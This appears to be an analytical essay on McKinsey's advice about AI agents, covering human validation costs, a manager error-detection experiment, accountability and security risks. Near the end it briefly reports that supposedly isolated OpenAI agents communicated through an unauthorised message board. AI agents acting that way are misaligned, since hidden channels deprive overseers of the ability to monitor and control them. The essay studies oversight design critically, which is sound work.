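In their 2024 McKinsey article, Chui and his co-authors wrote that, as well as testing and coaching agents, humans "must validate outputs for accuracy, compliance, and fairness". This checking takes up some of the time that agents save. An arrangement in which a person reviews or approves an AI system's work at set points is usually called a human in the loop. Chui and his co-authors did not say where those points should be, but told organisations to start considering "under what conditions and how" to introduce them.

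The main text of McKinsey's article mentions "a host of challenges and risks" without listing them, and refers readers to a sidebar called "Understanding the unique risks posed by agentic systems". A third-party abstract lists error cascades (mistakes that pass from one agent to the next), misuse and overtrust, and says businesses should align agents with values. The main text discusses none of these, so they probably come from the sidebar.

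### Where people come in, and what it costs

None of the article's four steps requires a person to approve anything. The system may ask the user for information or comments in the third step, and it acts in the fourth. A company that followed the steps literally could email 10,000 customers before anyone had read the message.

Of the three worked examples, only the marketing one includes a human review. Credit analysts can trace the figures in a loan memo but don't have to, and in the software example the only reviewer is another agent. Chui and his co-authors presumably meant their general rule to cover all three, but a reader who copied the designs would get very different amounts of oversight.

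They also gave no estimate of how long validation takes. Suppose, for illustration, that agents draft 40 documents a day and a person spends ten minutes checking each one, or 6 hours 40 minutes in total. If each document used to take half an hour to write, the company still saves two-thirds of the original 20 hours. If one document in five needs a complete rewrite by hand, the saving falls to just under half. If each document used to take only ten minutes to write, the company saves no time.

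Checking a random quarter of each day's 40 documents would take 1 hour 40 minutes. But if two of the 40 contain a serious error, even a perfect checker would find, on average, only one of the four errors made every two days.

The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization*, a later blog post, describes a manager with a small human team directing hundreds of agents. If 300 agents each produced one item a day that needed a ten-minute check, the checking would take 50 hours a day. Either the team would have to be larger, or most of the work would go out without a person checking it. In the same post, McKinsey warned that organisations risk losing their best people very quickly if they reduce them to checking AI output. That seems plausible, and it is a difficulty for the 2024 advice, which creates a lot of checking.

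In the post, McKinsey advises matching oversight to autonomy. In the least autonomous workflows, people make the decisions and agents assist. In the next group, agents do more, but people keep the critical decisions. In "fully agentic" workflows, agents act alone while people monitor the results. McKinsey's example of a fully agentic workflow is a grocery retailer whose agents recommend products to shoppers, which raised revenue by 5 to 10 percent. On McKinsey's podcast, Rich Isenberg similarly said that the main risk with an agent that looks things up is inaccuracy, but that one that approves invoices needs more human involvement because money is at stake.

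This is better than checking everything, but in both examples the need for approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bad grocery recommendation does the shopper almost no harm, so nobody needs to approve it. An agent that can only send payments has much less freedom, but it might need approval every time.

### How well do people check?

Human validation is only useful if people notice the errors. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and analysed an experiment with 813 of them. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers budgets.

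Managers who believed the drafts came from an AI tool caught about 41 percent of the errors, and about 30 percent of the items they flagged were not errors. They did no better when they believed a person had written the drafts. The task was rushed, at about four minutes a document, and the managers would probably have done better with their own company's budgets. Still, they were only about as good as the weak critic agent in the earlier error calculation.

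Wiles and colleagues designed the experiment to test how managers respond to different descriptions of a document's author, which bears directly on the article's idea of agents as virtual coworkers. All the managers saw the same documents. One group read that they had used an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisational chart. The third read the same about Alex, a human employee.

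Across the whole sample, presenting the AI as an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organization charts, who made up 23 percent of those surveyed. In that subgroup, the employee label lowered a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms by 16 percent. It also raised the share who asked for a second reviewer from 50 to about 72 percent, when asking could reduce their reward. Managers assigned 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

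Popular accounts have not always separated the subgroup's results from the overall results. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues presented the research in Harvard Business Review, in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. Boston Consulting Group's online summary of their article says that managers found 18 percent fewer errors, and gives the shifts of 9 and 8 points as if they applied to everyone. The shifts match the subgroup's, and the 18 percent is close to the subgroup's fall in errors caught, from 37 percent to about 30. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly reports that the overall differences were insignificant.

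Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also leaves out the subgroup. She adds that people assigned an AI employee were 7 percent more worried about AI replacing them, but Wiles and colleagues found no effect of the label on job insecurity. They found that managers whose own leaders described AI as a teammate were more worried, but that is a correlation.

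Three of the paper's four authors, Hsu, Bedard and Kropp, work at BCG's research institute. BCG competes with McKinsey and also sells advice on adopting AI, and a warning that applies to every manager would attract more potential clients than one that applies to about a quarter of them.

The subgroup result deserves moderate weight. It rests on roughly 60 managers per group, and Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance but do not say whether they registered this split. Companies also choose whether to put agents on their charts, so the two groups of managers may differ in other ways. Reassuringly, the same pattern did not appear when the researchers split the sample by AI use, industry or company size instead.

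The extra requests for review are also less worrying than Kropp suggested when he described them to Rogelberg as people "passing the buck". The experiment rewarded managers for requesting review when they had caught fewer than half the errors, and most in this subgroup probably had. Requesting review was therefore usually the right decision, though in a real company it would also take up a colleague's time.

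### Should companies manage agents like staff?

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, had already made the opposite case in Harvard Business Review that March. He argued that companies should treat agents "less like new technology and more like employees", with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, while humans remain responsible for oversight and risk. He recommended writing job descriptions for agents and assigning them human supervisors, and expected this to improve adoption, partly by presenting agents as solutions to things that frustrate staff. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, made a similar case, though some of their recommendations are technical, such as giving each agent its own digital identity and limited permissions.

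The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiles and colleagues also want an accountable human owner for each agent and minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies can name their agents and put them on charts if they manage the effect on staff. A company could adopt nearly all of Fuller's measures without calling its agents employees.

The remaining dispute is whether comparing AI to employees helps. In the experiment, calling AI an employee did not significantly increase managers' wish to adopt it, but about 90 percent of them wanted to adopt it anyway, which left little room for an increase. Fuller recommends job descriptions and supervision, and the experiment did not test these over months of real work.

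Chui and his co-authors sensibly used the comparison to argue that agents must prove themselves before working independently. It works less well when something goes wrong. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that an AI's mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology." A company can retrain, discipline or dismiss a person who keeps making mistakes, and that prospect gives the person a reason to be careful. None of this works on software, so if the manager feels less responsible, nobody else takes on that responsibility.

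### Who answers for a mistake?

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, covered this question in more detail. It distinguished between the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a system on the model and connects it to tools, and the user who gives the system a goal.

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let the agent spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore want at least one person or organisation to be accountable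 for every uncompensated direct harm, and they want society to agree on what each party should do, so that it is clear who fell short.

The 2024 article doesn't divide up responsibility in this way. A bank that built the loan system might license a model from one company, buy the agent software from another and write the instructions itself. If the only rule is that humans must validate outputs, the bank's staff bear the whole burden, even when the fault lies in the model. That may sometimes be right. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a professional user, such as a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital, may bear more responsibility than a consumer who buys a similar agent. But a bank would want to agree with its suppliers on who is responsible before any loan goes bad.

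Shavit and colleagues also proposed limiting what an agent can do, requiring approval for some actions, monitoring the agent automatically and being able to interrupt it. Chui and his co-authors covered testing and wanted analysts to be able to trace an agent's work, but their main text doesn't discuss restricting an agent's permissions or switching it off. Shavit and colleagues also left many questions open, and wrote that they did not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

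McKinsey later addressed part of this in its blog post on accountability, distinguishing the person who uses an agent's work from the person who builds and adjusts the agent. In an email campaign, for example, a marketing manager might be responsible for approving the content, and a marketing operations specialist for how the agents are set up.

Some AI researchers went much further in 2025 and argued against full autonomy, because the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Chui and his co-authors thought an agent could earn its independence. The researchers' premise is hard to dispute, but the benefits grow with autonomy too, since an agent that asks permission at every step saves little time. Ruling out full autonomy in every case also means believing that no amount of testing can make up for having nobody able to step in. That is most convincing where mistakes are serious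 and irreversible, and where the agent will meet situations that nobody tested. The grocery system is no counterexample, because people still monitor and adjust it.

### Risks that checking the output can miss

McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, a later guide for technology leaders, calls agents "digital insiders". Like employees, they have access to a company's systems, and they can do harm by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of them.

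One of the guide's examples resembles the 2024 loan design, but with a single error. An agent that processes credit data misclassifies a short-term debt as income. The scoring agent uses the inflated income and gives the applicant a high score, which leads the approval agent to make a risky loan. A person who reads only the final recommendation will see no mismatch between the score and the income.

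Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this kind of failure by inserting false facts at the first stage of a chain of agents. A wrong number fed into a calculation, then a narrative and finally an approved conclusion, and it became harder to detect at each stage. The probability of an error escaping was 24.6 percent at the first handoff and 48.3 percent at the second. Their agents had no verification between stages, so a design with a good critic should do better. The result also suggests that a human reviewer with ten minutes would probably catch more errors by comparing the extracted figures with the borrower's accounts than by reading the finished memo.

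Other failures can occur even when the output is correct. In another example from the guide, a customer-support agent consults an outside fraud-detection agent and sends it unnecessary personal information. The customer's query is resolved, and nobody notices the leak because nobody logged the exchange. Validating the answer wouldn't prevent this. McKinsey recommended controlling which data and systems each agent can reach, recording agents' actions and the reasoning behind them, rehearsing failures, and preparing a way to shut agents down. It also pointed out that European data-protection law lets people refuse decisions based solely on automated processing. Human involvement may therefore be a legal matter for a European lender, as well as a design choice.

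McKinsey wrote in the same guide that 80 percent of organisations had already encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, including improper data exposure and unauthorised access. The figure presumably covers only organisations that use agents, since far fewer than 80 percent of companies were scaling them. It is decent evidence that such problems are common, but we can learn little from it about how dangerous they are, because a company with one minor incident in a million tasks counts the same as one with a serious incident every week.

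The 2024 article and McKinsey's 2025 explainer also treated collaboration between agents as an advantage. In the explainer, McKinsey partner Aaron Bawcom said that agents working together "can develop unexpected behaviors and skills" and become more than the sum of their parts. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board.

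Chui and his co-authors do not seem to have foreseen this. In their design, agents coordinate on tasks assigned by a manager agent, and people check what the team delivers. The nearest risks in the abstract, error cascades and misuse, involve mistakes and bad intentions on the part of users, not agents organising among themselves. McKinsey's security guide came closer, warning about agents exchanging data without oversight and advising companies to authenticate and log the agents' messages. But a company can only log the channels it knows about. The guide's advice to run agents in self-contained environments is more relevant, although OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too.
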